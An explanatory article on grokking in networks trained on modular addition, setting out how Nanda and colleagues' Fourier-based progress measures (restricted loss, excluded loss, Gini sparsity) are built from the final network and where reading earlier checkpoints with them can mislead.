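# Reading grokking with the final model's Fourier features: how the progress measures work, what justifies them and where they fail

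## Grokking, modular addition and measuring training with features of the final model

Grokking is a pattern in which a neural network fits its training examples early, keeps failing on unseen examples for a long time, and then starts to get those right with no change in the data or training procedure. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it in *Grokking*, in networks trained on small arithmetic tables. In their most extreme case, division modulo 97 with half of the table as training data, the network reached near-perfect accuracy on the training half in under 1,000 steps but took almost a million steps to reach it on the other half.

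Much of the later work uses modular addition. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how one trained network does the addition, then looked for the features they had found in copies of the network from earlier in training. This method gives a detailed picture of the long stretch of training in which nothing seems to happen, but features taken from the final network may not describe how the earlier copies work.

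### The task and the standard setup

Modular addition works like arithmetic on a clock. If a + b is P or more, you subtract P, so 9 + 5 gives 2 on a twelve-hour clock. In the main experiment of Nanda and colleagues, P is 113, so a and b each run from 0 to 112 and there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs. Each number enters the network as a list of 113 entries, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. This encoding carries no information about size or order, so the network can learn that 5 follows 4, or that 112 is next to 0, only from the sums themselves.

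The network is a one-layer transformer, a very small relative of the networks behind language models. An embedding matrix turns each input symbol into 128 numbers, four attention heads bring the information about a and b together, a layer of 512 hidden neurons processes it, and an output matrix produces 113 scores, one for each candidate answer c. These raw scores are the logits. Exponentiating them and dividing by their sum turns them into probabilities, and the loss on one question is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the right answer:

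loss = ln( Σ exp(logit of c) ) − logit of the right answer, with the sum over all 113 candidates c.

A network that gives every candidate the same score has a loss of ln 113, about 4.73, which is the chance level. A network that scores wrong answers much higher than the right one has a higher loss, and values well above 4.73 are common in this literature. The finished network's loss on unseen pairs is about 0.00000024.

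Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830 of them, and tested on the rest. They used AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, for 40,000 epochs. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and here each pass made one update to the weights. Weight decay shrinks every weight towards zero, at these settings by 0.1% per update, so a weight that the gradient no longer changes loses half its size in about 700 epochs. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, while test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then climbed to near 100%. This happened in all five runs, which started from different random weights.

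Grokking needs the right amount of data. With 10% or 20% of the pairs, the networks did not generalise within 40,000 epochs, and with 60% or more they generalised without a delay. Grokking also depended on regularisation, meaning methods such as weight decay that favour simpler solutions. The networks of Nanda and colleagues did not grok without it. This is not a general rule, because Power and colleagues used no weight decay in the million-step example above. On a different task, composing permutations of five objects, they found that adding weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most of the other changes they tried.

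A checkpoint is a copy of the weights from one moment in training. An ablation removes a component of the computation to test whether performance depends on it. When Nanda and colleagues set the output of the attention heads in the finished network to zero, the loss jumped to 24.3, far worse than chance. They also zeroed the path that lets information bypass the hidden neurons, but accuracy did not change and the loss stayed below one millionth, which shows that the network needs the heads but not the bypass.

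### Waves on the integers modulo P

Any quantity that depends on one number modulo 113 is just a list of 113 values. One row of the embedding matrix is such a list, with one weight for each input symbol. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites the list as a sum of waves:

f(x) = m + Σ [ Aₖ cos(2πkx/113) + Bₖ sin(2πkx/113) ], with the sum over k = 1, 2, …, 56.

Here m is the average of the list, and k is the frequency, the number of full cycles a wave completes as x goes from 0 to 113. Aₖ is 2/113 times the sum of the list entries, each multiplied by the cosine of frequency k at the same x. Bₖ uses the sine instead. Many papers combine the two into one complex number. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), for instance, computes the sum of f(x)·exp(−2πikx/P) over x for the incoming weights of each hidden neuron and takes its squared magnitude as the neuron's power at frequency k.

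There are only 56 distinct frequencies because, on whole numbers, frequency 113 − k takes the same values as frequency k, apart from a change of sign in the sine. One constant, 56 cosines and 56 sines make 113 mutually orthogonal functions. They form a basis, called the Fourier basis, so a weighted sum of them can reproduce any list of 113 values exactly. The same holds in two variables. For a fixed candidate c, the logits form a table of 12,769 values, one for each pair (a, b), and a weighted sum of the 113 × 113 products of a basis function in a with a basis function in b can reproduce any such table exactly.

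Even a table of memorised answers or a network with random weights has an exact Fourier decomposition. The coefficients become informative when a few of them are large and the others are close to zero. In the final network of Nanda and colleagues, the embedding had appreciable size at 6 of the 56 frequencies, and later parts of the network made significant use of 5 of those.

Waves suit this task because angles wrap around just as numbers do in arithmetic modulo P. For a frequency k, each number a gets the angle wa, where w = 2πk/P. Adding the angles of a and b gives w(a + b). If a + b is at least P, reducing it modulo P subtracts P, which changes the angle by wP = 2πk. That is k complete turns, so the position on the circle stays the same. With P = 113 and k = 1, the number 100 sits at 100/113 of a turn and 50 at 50/113. Together they make 150/113, or one full turn plus 37/113, which matches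 150 modulo 113 = 37. Multiplying two complex phases adds their angles, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts this multiplication with storing all P² pairs.

A network holds sines and cosines rather than angles, but the school identities do the addition:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Each candidate answer c is scored by cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c equals a + b modulo P. With a single frequency, some wrong candidates score almost as high. Because 113 is prime, there are wrong candidates that score 0.998 for every k. At k = 14, these are the candidates that differ from the right answer by 8. At k = 35 the same candidates score −0.990, so adding the two cosines puts them far below the right answer. Summing over several frequencies completes the procedure that Nanda and colleagues named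 Fourier multiplication.

### Measuring what accuracy does not show

Accuracy depends only on which candidate has the highest score, and the training loss can be just as uninformative about changes inside the network. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, point out that a network can classify every training pair correctly at any loss between zero and the chance level. They also trained twenty small networks on addition modulo 31 and examined a stretch of training they had fixed in advance. During that stretch, each run's training loss varied by less than 8% and every training pair stayed correctly classified, while accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%.

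A progress measure is meant to make such change visible. In work on grokking, it is a number that can be computed at every checkpoint and should change earlier and more smoothly than the visible behaviour. Some published definitions are stricter than others. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) introduced the notion in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* while studying a different problem. They wanted quantities that depend on the weights and predict how long training will take to succeed. Nanda and colleagues wanted measures that precede the sudden change, have a causal link to it and vary more smoothly. Their measures meet the older definition only in part, because, as they concede, the measures do not predict when the change will come.

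In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that researchers usually get a progress measure by analysing the completed mechanism at the end of training and then going back to the earlier checkpoints. They add that nearly all demonstrations of internal change preceding a change in behaviour are retrospective in this way.

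An end-state reader is a procedure that measures every earlier checkpoint with the same features, taken from the finished network. The two main measures of Nanda and colleagues are end-state readers. Restricted loss keeps only the finished network's frequencies and a constant in the logits, and excluded loss removes those frequencies. The sum of the squared weights, which they also plotted, is not an end-state reader, because computing it at epoch 3,000 doesn't require knowing how the run ends.

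The distance between the current weights and the final weights is the crudest measure based on the final model, and it shows the danger most clearly. It always ends at zero, whether the network grokked, memorised or learned nothing, so its fall is not evidence that a mechanism was forming. The progress of a more refined measure may also be partly guaranteed, to a degree that depends on what the measure uses from the end of the run.

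### Basis, subset and form

A reader of the Fourier kind makes three separate choices, and they do not all borrow equally.

The **basis** is the set of functions used to write the weights or logits, here sines and cosines. The Fourier basis can express any weights or logits, so using it loses no information, and a network that has memorised its data merely looks untidy in it. There were also hints of this basis before anyone had worked out the algorithm. Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition, joined each number to the one 8 further on, and saw the circular layout of the task.

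Choosing the **subset** is the first step that discards anything. It keeps a few of the 56 frequencies, and there are about 3.8 million ways to pick five. The main run of Nanda and colleagues ended with 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Another run with the same settings and a different random start ended with 2, 9, 19 and 31, and a third with 40, 44 and 53. The task could hardly have singled out any of these, because multiplying every number by the same non-zero constant modulo 113 keeps all the sums true but turns each frequency into another one. For a network whose inputs are abstract symbols, the two versions are the same problem. The reason a run ends with 14 rather than 15 must therefore lie in the random starting weights, the particular training pairs or the course of training.

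Some measures don't require choosing frequencies. Nanda and colleagues mention a version of excluded loss that removes each of the 56 frequencies in turn and takes the largest result, and they report broadly similar curves. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan measure the share of the hidden neurons' variation that depends only on a + b, at any frequency.

The **form** is the rule by which the frequencies combine into an answer. For each frequency there are four products of a wave in a with a wave in b. Two combinations of these products depend only on a + b, and two only on a − b. Fourier multiplication uses the combinations in a + b, turns them into cos(w(a+b−c)) and adds up the cosines. Because the right answer depends only on a + b, the task requires the ranking of the candidates to depend only on a + b, but it doesn't require this of the intermediate steps. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan calculate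 that in one theoretically optimal network, whose neurons square their inputs, only two fifths of the hidden variation depends on a + b alone, because squaring a sum of two waves also produces terms in a − b, 2a and 2b. The combining step can also be described in other ways. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) characterises what trained two-layer networks do as majority voting among frequencies.

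Each of the three choices could come from the task or only from hindsight. A researcher could have made a task-given choice before training began, so applying it to an early checkpoint uses no information from the end of the run. A choice that only the finished network can supply needs further justification. On a first look, the basis has the strongest case for coming from the task, the subset has the weakest, and the form is in between. Even the case for the basis is incomplete. As *From Approximation to Emergence* observes, Fourier analysis describes an efficient solution that exists, whereas grokking concerns the path by which a particular network and training procedure find that solution, delay it or miss it.

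## Building the measures from the finished network

The measures use the finished network's key frequencies and the form in which the network combines them. Nanda and colleagues read the frequencies off the weights, proposed an algorithm that uses them, and tested it on the finished network. They then turned two of those tests into measures for earlier checkpoints.

### Finding the key frequencies

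The finished network's logits come almost entirely from its 512 hidden neurons, because the bypass around them contributes little. Two matrices connect the neurons to the logits with no nonlinear step between them, so you can multiply them into a single 113 × 512 matrix, the neuron-logit map W_L. Each column lists how much one neuron, when active, adds to the logit of each of the 113 candidates.

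A column is a list of 113 values, so the Fourier transform described earlier applies to it, with the candidate c in place of x. At frequency k, neuron n has a cosine coefficient uₖ(n) and a sine coefficient vₖ(n). Across all 512 neurons, these form two vectors at each frequency, whose lengths show how strongly that frequency contributes to the map. In the main run, frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 stand out, and the coefficients at the other 51 are close to zero. Nanda and colleagues keep the frequencies with nontrivial coefficients and give no numerical cut-off. The gap in this run is so wide that any sensible cut-off gives the same five, but anyone analysing a network with a less clear gap would have to choose a cut-off and report it.

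The embedding gives a slightly different list of frequencies because it includes a sixth that later layers barely use. The neuron-logit map is a better basis for measuring what the network uses to answer, because the frequencies in it feed directly into the scores.

Balcells (2024), in *Grokking Modular Addition*, found the same five frequencies with a different method, in a replication using saved checkpoints that appear to come from the same run. Balcells ran all 12,769 pairs through the final checkpoint, arranged each neuron's activations in a 113 × 113 table, and assigned each neuron the frequency that accounted for most of its variation. Every neuron was assigned one of the five key frequencies. For 433 of the neurons, that frequency explained at least 85% of the variation: 44 neurons at frequency 14, 93 at 35, 145 at 41, 87 at 42 and 64 at 52. The other 79 neurons fire on nearly every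 input and fit a single frequency less well.

### The Fourier multiplication algorithm

Nanda and colleagues claim that the network carries out these steps at each key frequency k, with wₖ = 2πk/113:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa), and does the same for b.
2. The attention heads and hidden neurons multiply these waves and combine the products into cos(wₖ(a+b)) and sin(wₖ(a+b)), following the two addition identities given earlier.
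3. The neuron-logit map brings in the candidate answer:
cos(wₖ(a+b−c)) = cos(wₖ(a+b))cos(wₖc) + sin(wₖ(a+b))sin(wₖc)
4. The same map adds up the results, so that the logit of c is roughly Σ αₖ cos(wₖ(a+b−c)), where αₖ is the strength of frequency k.

Step 3 has a plus sign where the corresponding formula in Balcells has a minus sign. The minus sign would give cos(wₖ(a+b+c)) and put the peak at the negative of the correct sum.

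Steps 3 and 4 are easy for a network because cos(wₖc) and sin(wₖc) are fixed numbers for each candidate c. The weights can store them, and the rest is a weighted sum. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, which a linear layer cannot do.

Part of the multiplication happens in the attention heads. A head outputs a weighted average of what it reads from a and from b, and the weights themselves depend on a and b. In the main run, the weight on a closely follows

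0.5 + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) + β(sin(wa) − sin(wb)),

with one frequency per head and constants α and β. This formula explains about 98% or more of the variance in each of the four heads. Two heads, at frequencies 35 and 52, apply such weights to waves of the same frequency, which produces products of waves. The other two heads both follow frequency 42, but with opposite signs, so their variations cancel. Together they pass on all five frequencies and make them larger. Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that these heads make up for it.

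The products at the remaining frequencies seem to come from the hidden neurons. Each neuron applies a ReLU, which replaces negative inputs with zero and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Because of the bend at zero, its response to the sum of two waves differs from the sum of its responses to each wave, and part of the difference looks like their product. Balcells relays this argument from ARENA, a training course in AI safety research, and admits to not fully understanding it. The reading notes *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model* raise a similar doubt about whether the network uses the addition identities as described.

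The least worked-out part of the algorithm is how the hidden layer makes waves in a + b at the key frequencies. The progress measures act on the logits, so they depend on the network producing these waves, but not on a correct account of how the hidden layer makes them.

### Checking the algorithm

Start with the weights. If the algorithm is right, five cosines and five sines in c should be enough to rebuild the neuron-logit map:

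W_L(c, n) ≈ Σ [ cos(wₖc) uₖ(n) + sin(wₖc) vₖ(n) ], with the sum over the five key frequencies.

The part of W_L that this approximation misses has a norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) below 0.55% of the norm of W_L. If a matrix of random numbers were approximated with ten of the 113 possible waves, the missed part would have about 95% of the matrix's norm.

The lists uₖ and vₖ can also be used to check the hidden layer. Nanda and colleagues multiplied each neuron's activation by its entry in uₖ, summed the results, and examined the total as a function of a and b. According to the algorithm, the total should be a multiple of cos(wₖ(a+b)). At frequency 14, the two largest terms were 44.6 cos(w₁₄a)cos(w₁₄b) and −43.6 sin(w₁₄a)sin(w₁₄b). If their coefficients were equal in size, the two terms would combine exactly into a multiple of cos(w₁₄(a+b)). Across the ten directions,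 a single wave in a + b explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance.

They then fitted the formula in step 4 to the logits. The fit has only five adjustable numbers, one αₖ per frequency, and explains 95% of the variance across all 113 × 113 × 113 (about 1.44 million) logits. Since the neuron-logit map consists almost entirely of the expected waves in c, most of the unexplained 5% must come from how the hidden activations depend on a and b.

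A good fit doesn't prove that performance depends on the fitted part. Nanda and colleagues therefore replaced or removed parts of the finished network and measured the loss again:

| Change to the finished network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with combinations of waves and their products at one frequency | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the waves in a + b at the key frequencies in each neuron | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
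| Keep only the ten directions uₖ and vₖ in the hidden activations | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with the five fitted cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten directions uₖ and vₖ from the hidden activations | 5.27 |

The last row is the most important. Without those ten directions, the network's loss is higher than the chance level of 4.73, even though the other 502 dimensions of the hidden layer are untouched. Four more runs with different random starts gave a similar result. Removing the key frequencies from their logits raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing everything else lowered it to about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

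The improvements in the middle of the table are smaller than they look. When the loss is tiny, minus its natural logarithm is the right answer's lead, in logits, over all the wrong answers combined. Reducing the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ widens this lead only from about 15.2 to 16.4. The wider lead supports the view that the discarded components are mostly noise, but the network was already answering every question correctly.

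Some of the agreement also follows simply from the network being right. As *Neel’s Modular Arithmetic Model* points out, finding a + b at the end of the network doesn't show how the network computed it, and its accuracy already implied that the sum was there. The concentration on five frequencies is more informative. A complete table of right answers, with a score of M for the correct candidate and zero for the others, has the exact decomposition

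(M/113) [ 1 + 2 Σ cos(wₖ(a+b−c)) ], with the sum over all 56 frequencies.

Such a table uses every frequency equally. The finished network clearly does not.

The formula fits other networks with varying success. Nanda and colleagues trained more one-layer networks on larger shares of the data. For networks trained on 40%, 60%, 70% or 90% of the pairs, the five-cosine type of fit, using each network's own frequencies, explained between 94.9% and 99.0% of the variance in the logits. A network trained on 80% had only two key frequencies, 38 and 41, and the fit explained 63.9%, even though its loss on unseen pairs was below one millionth. For two-layer networks, the figure ranged from 84% to 92%. They conclude that every network that was trained with weight decay and generalised uses some variation of the algorithm. Because of this variation, a measure built on the textbook form will capture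 less of what the 80% network does.

### Restricted and excluded loss

To compute either loss at a checkpoint, you first run all 12,769 pairs through it. Write L_c(a,b) for the logit of candidate c and m_c for its average over all pairs. For each key frequency, measure how much of the logit follows a wave in a + b:

Cₖ(c) = (2/113²) Σ L_c(a,b) cos(wₖ(a+b))
Sₖ(c) = (2/113²) Σ L_c(a,b) sin(wₖ(a+b))

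Both sums run over all pairs. Now collect the contributions of the five key frequencies:

K_c(a,b) = Σ [ Cₖ(c) cos(wₖ(a+b)) + Sₖ(c) sin(wₖ(a+b)) ]

The two measures use this key part in opposite ways:

restricted logits = m_c + K_c(a,b)
excluded logits = L_c(a,b) − K_c(a,b)

Putting these logits into the ordinary loss formula and averaging over pairs gives the **restricted loss** and the **excluded loss**. A low restricted loss means the key frequencies alone are enough to answer well, and a high excluded loss means the network cannot answer well without them.

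Only the list of frequencies and the use of waves in a + b come from the finished network. The coefficients Cₖ(c) and Sₖ(c) come from the checkpoint under study and can vary with c in any way, so an early network need not score candidates with cos(wₖ(a+b−c)). If its waves favour the wrong candidates, the restricted loss will be high.

The progress measures work on the logits rather than the weights because the logits are an exact sum of Fourier components. Removing some components leaves the others unchanged, so the change in loss shows how much the removed ones contributed to the answers. Changing a weight matrix early in the network has less predictable effects, because it alters the input to everything downstream. The weights can also contain structure that the network hardly uses, like the sixth frequency in the embedding. However, the logits reveal little about where in the network the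 components come from.

Nanda and colleagues compute the excluded loss on the training data. During the long plateau, the network answers the training pairs correctly, but it could be using memorisation, the general algorithm or a mixture. Removing the key frequencies helps to distinguish these possibilities. The loss on unseen pairs is already high at that stage, so a further increase would be hard to interpret. The Fourier transform still has to use all pairs, because the waves are orthogonal on the full 113 × 113 grid but not on an arbitrary 30% of it.

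Their definition of restricted loss doesn't specify which pairs to average over, but the choice makes almost no difference. The restricted logits depend only on a + b modulo 113, so two pairs with the same sum get the same restricted loss, whether or not either was in the training data. The averages could differ only if some sums were more common in the training set than others, and a random 30% of the pairs covers all sums fairly evenly. Balcells plots a close counterpart, called "trig loss", for all pairs and for the training pairs, and the two curves coincide. Balcells takes this as a sign that the network uses the waves only for the general solution, since a memorised solution would help more on the training pairs, but the curves would agree almost exactly whatever the network was doing.

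The same property makes restricted loss useful. If you keep only the waves in a + b, pairs with the same sum get the same scores, so restricted loss is low only if those scores work for every sum.

The excluded loss has variants too. Nanda and colleagues remove all five frequencies together in their main measure, while the code in Balcells removes one at a time. Removing one at a time gives much lower curves, because the remaining frequencies can often still pick out the right answer. In a related test on the finished network, Balcells removed the contribution of one group of neurons at a time. The loss rose only to 0.0002 without the frequency-14 group, and to 0.024 without the frequency-52 group, the most important one. Excluded losses from different papers are therefore directly comparable only if they use the same version.

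### Twenty terms or forty

Nanda and colleagues write that they keep a constant and 20 terms when they define restricted loss. Earlier, they write that they remove all but 40 of the 113 × 113 components to keep only the key frequencies in the finished network's logits. They don't explain why the numbers differ, but counting the terms at one frequency suggests a reason.

At each frequency, the two-variable Fourier basis contains four single waves (the cosine and sine of wₖa and of wₖb) and four products of a wave in a with a wave in b. Five frequencies therefore give 20 products, or 40 terms with the single waves included. The test on the finished network probably kept both kinds of term, while the restricted loss keeps only the products.

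Even with 20 terms, the definition leaves some room for interpretation, because the products can form waves in a − b as well as in a + b. Keeping all four products for each frequency, with separate coefficients, includes the a − b waves. The verbal definition suggests keeping only cos(wₖ(a+b)) and sin(wₖ(a+b)), which gives ten independent directions built from the 20 products.

The available code supports the narrower reading. Nanda and colleagues provide their training code through a companion page, *grokking paper*, and *Neel’s Modular Arithmetic Model* describes how their analysis notebook writes out each two-variable wave as a product of one-variable waves instead of calling a library routine. Balcells reproduces code for the training metrics and attributes most of it to Nanda. That code builds the two directions

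[ cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb) ] / √2
[ sin(wₖa)cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa)sin(wₖb) ] / √2

with each product scaled to length 1, and projects the logits onto them. This removes the a − b waves, as do the formulas for restricted and excluded loss given above. The code also settles a smaller question. Balcells's text describes excluded loss as a loss over the entire dataset, but the function next to it selects the training pairs, in line with the original definition.

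In the finished network, the extra terms are small. The logits have only 20 large components, all products in nearly the right proportions to form a + b waves. In the frequency-14 example above, coefficients of 44.6 and −43.6 give a wave of size 44.1 in a + b and one of size 0.5 in a − b. The choice of which terms to keep still affects very small losses. Nanda and colleagues got a loss of 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ by keeping 40 terms, while Balcells got 1.05 × 10⁻⁹ by keeping only the a + b waves. Balcells averaged over all pairs rather than just the unseen ones, but most of the gap probably comes from the terms that the a + b version discards. An earlier checkpoint might have much larger single waves or a − b waves, so it's important to say which version you computed.

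### Fourier sparsity

The third measure looks at the weights. For the embedding and for the neuron-logit map, Nanda and colleagues compute the size of every Fourier component and then ask how unequal the sizes are. They use the Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality. With N sizes sorted from smallest to largest, x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ x_N, and their total T, it is

G = 1 − 2 Σ (xᵢ/T) · (N − i + ½)/N, with the sum over i = 1, 2, …, N.

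If all the sizes are equal, G is 0. If m of them are equal and the rest are zero, G is 1 − m/N, so a matrix with five equally strong frequencies out of 56 would score about 0.91. A matrix of independent random weights scores close to 0, since its strength spreads almost evenly over the frequencies.

This calculation doesn't require the list of key frequencies. But it assumes that concentration on a few frequencies is what to look for, and a high value doesn't show that the network uses those frequencies to compute its answers.

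A low Gini coefficient can also be misleading, because the embedding alone may not show most of what a network has learned. Nanda and colleagues trained some networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, instead of weight decay. Two of them reached a loss below 10⁻⁸ on unseen pairs, and sums of cosines explained 86% and 89% of the variance in their logits. But their embeddings had Gini coefficients of only about 0.25, compared with 0.75 to 0.80 for most of the one-layer networks trained with weight decay.

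### A worked example with five numbers

A small example shows how restricted and excluded loss can move while the ordinary losses suggest something else. Take addition modulo 5 and suppose that a network's logits have two parts:

logit of c = A cos(2π(a+b−c)/5) + (M if c is the memorised label for this pair, otherwise 0)

The cosine is the general solution, with a single frequency of strength A. It equals 1 for the right answer, 0.309 for the two neighbouring answers and −0.809 for the other two. The bonus M represents memorisation. It is added to the right answer on training pairs and, in this example, to a neighbouring wrong answer on unseen pairs. We assume for now that the bonus has no component at the key frequency and the same average for every candidate. Restricting the logits then removes its effect, and excluding the key frequency leaves it intact.

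Set A = 5 and M = 10. On the unseen pair, the right answer scores 5 and the wrong answer with the bonus scores 1.545 + 10 = 11.545. The other three score 1.545, −4.045 and −4.045. The loss is

ln( e⁵ + e^11.545 + e^1.545 + 2e^−4.045 ) − 5 ≈ 6.55,

far above the chance level of ln 5 ≈ 1.61. Restricting the logits removes the bonus, and the right answer now leads its neighbours by 3.455 and the other two by 9.045:

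restricted loss = ln( 1 + 2e^−3.455 + 2e^−9.045 ) ≈ 0.061.

On a training pair, removing the cosine leaves 10 for the right answer and 0 for the rest:

excluded loss = ln( 1 + 4e^−10 ) ≈ 0.00018.

The same arithmetic for other values of A and M gives:

| Wave A | Bonus M | Loss on a training pair | Loss on the unseen pair | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.00018 | 10.0 | 1.61 | 0.00018 |
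| 5 | 10 | 0.000003 | 6.55 | 0.061 | 0.00018 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.00016 | 2.62 | 0.061 | 0.0099 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 1.61 |

In the second row, the general solution is good enough to answer every question by itself, but the network still gets the unseen pair badly wrong because the bonus outweighs it. Only the restricted loss shows this. The excluded loss is the same as in the first row, because it measures how well the logits do without the wave, and the bonus has not changed. Between the second and third rows, the bonus shrinks while the wave stays the same, and of the two measures only the excluded loss changes. In the last row the bonus is gone, and removing the wave leaves five equal scores.

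A rising excluded loss can therefore mean that memorisation is fading, even if the general solution has not grown. Neither measure can replace the other, and they are most useful together.

The assumption about the bonus needs checking, because a bonus on correct answers is related to a + b. Suppose a network puts a bonus M on the right answer for a fraction f of all pairs, spread evenly over the possible sums, and does nothing on the rest. The decomposition of the answer table above shows that this pattern contains a wave of strength 2fM/P at every frequency. With P = 5, M = 10 and f = 0.6, the strength is 2.4, about half that of the genuine wave in the second row, so the assumption is badly wrong for a real network of this size.

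It works much better in the main experiment. With P = 113 and 30% of the pairs, each frequency gets 0.0053M. A bonus M of about 18.5 is enough for a training loss of one millionth. Removing five frequencies would then lower the right answer's score by about 0.5 and leave the excluded loss below 2 × 10⁻⁶. This supports Nanda and colleagues' expectation that memorisation spreads over the Fourier components and that removing a few of them barely affects it. However, the calculation applies to an ideal lookup table, and a network that memorises with shared weights could put more of its memorised signal on the key frequencies.

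## What the measures showed at earlier checkpoints

Nanda and colleagues computed restricted loss, excluded loss, the Gini coefficients and the sum of the squared weights at checkpoints throughout the main run. They used the shapes of the curves to divide training into three phases: memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out one identifiable computation, here Fourier multiplication.

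| | Memorisation (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls | flat | stays low |
| Test loss | high | flat and high | drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling, after a bend |
| Excluded loss | falls with training loss | rises | levels off |
| Gini coefficients | nearly flat | rise slowly | rise sharply |
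| Sum of squared weights | rises | falls smoothly | falls sharply |

### Reading the three phases

During memorisation, excluded loss falls together with training loss. The network can therefore fit the training pairs without the waves at the key frequencies. Restricted loss stays high, so those waves alone are not yet enough to produce the right answers. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the network isn't using the key frequencies at this stage. But very weak waves would barely change either loss, so the evidence shows only that any such waves are too weak to matter.

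During circuit formation, restricted loss starts to fall, so the key frequencies have begun to favour the right answers for sums in general, not just memorised pairs. Excluded loss rises at the same time, so the rest of the logits fits the training pairs less well. Together, the two curves support the view that the network gradually replaces one way of answering the training pairs with another.

The falling sum of squared weights suggests that weight decay drives this replacement. With the main run's settings, a weight would shrink to about 0.03% of its size over these 8,000 epochs if the gradient stopped counteracting the decay. Any memorised component that is still large at epoch 9,400 is therefore large because the training loss maintained it.

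Test loss finally drops during cleanup. Nanda and colleagues explain that the Fourier circuit now solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so weight decay removes what is left of the memorised solution. The jump in the Gini coefficients fits this explanation, since removing weights that are spread over many frequencies leaves the rest concentrated in the few key ones. But a Gini coefficient also rises if the key components grow while the others stay the same, so the jump alone can't confirm the explanation.

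### Why excluded loss can rise while training loss stays flat

Training loss depends on how far the right answer's score is above the others, and that lead can come from the waves, from memorisation or from both. As the waves supply more of the lead, the training loss puts less pressure on the memorised scores to stay large. Weight decay can then shrink those scores without reducing the total lead. Excluded loss shows this shrinkage because it is calculated with the waves removed.

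The modulo-5 example from the previous section can show the size of this effect. Here the wave strength A grows while the memorised bonus M shrinks, so that the right answer keeps a lead of about 10 over its nearest rivals:

| Wave A | Bonus M | Loss on a training pair | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.00018 | 0.00018 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 0.00010 | 0.0060 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.00009 | 0.17 |
| 14.5 | 0 | 0.00009 | 1.61 |

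The training loss barely changes, while excluded loss climbs to the chance level for five answers.

The example explains the flat test loss less well. If the bonus on a wrong answer to an unseen pair shrank at the same rate, the loss on that pair would fall from 10 to 3.1 by the second row and to 0.02 by the third. But in the main run, test loss stayed flat for about 8,000 epochs. The memorising part of the network presumably kept giving large scores to wrong answers on unseen pairs long after the waves had partly replaced it on the training pairs.

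### Other seeds, network sizes and primes

Nanda and colleagues found the same phases in their four other runs, with different random seeds for the initial weights. All five runs finished memorising by around epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup came at different times. In each of the four other runs, restricted loss fell before test loss did, and the Gini coefficients rose slowly at first and quickly during cleanup. Nanda and colleagues don't plot excluded loss for these four runs.

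In the one two-layer transformer run shown, excluded loss again changed fairly smoothly before the network generalised. Slingshots, which are sudden spikes in the loss during training, make the two-layer curves harder to read.

The experiments with other primes and amounts of data mostly replicate grokking and the final algorithm. Nanda and colleagues plot ordinary losses for these runs, not the progress measures. Networks trained on addition modulo 109 behaved like the main one. With P = 53, the networks never generalised at a weight decay of 1 but did grok at 5. Nanda and colleagues found no setting that produced grokking with P = 401. Those networks generalised immediately when trained on 20% or 30% of the pairs, and memorised without ever generalising when trained on 5% or 10%.

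A larger test of the progress measures comes from Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*. They trained the same kind of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 and saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, where one step is equivalent to one epoch in the main run. All 29 networks that grokked had at least 99% training accuracy by step 250, but they reached 95% test accuracy at very different times, between steps 6,500 and 21,000. Mehendale and Chopra aligned the runs at the moment each reached 95% and averaged the measures:

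| Average test accuracy | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|
| 15.7% | 2.09 | 4.8 |
| 26.2% | 1.37 | 8.1 |
| 57.7% | 0.64 | 14.7 |
| 82.4% | 0.26 | 16.6 |
| 96.9% | 0.12 | 16.2 |
| 99.9% | 0.03 | 14.0 |

The chance-level loss is ln 97, about 4.57. In the first row, 3,000 steps before the networks reach 95%, restricted loss is already less than half the chance level, although the networks get only one unseen pair in six right. This supports the main finding that the key frequencies alone can do much better than the whole network.

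The lead looks shorter when measured from the first visible improvement. Restricted loss was halfway down about 1,970 steps before the 95% mark, and excluded loss was halfway up about 1,030 steps before it, but test accuracy had already begun to rise by then. The figures show that the internal measures were ahead of the visible ones. They don't show that half of the internal change happened while test accuracy was still at chance.

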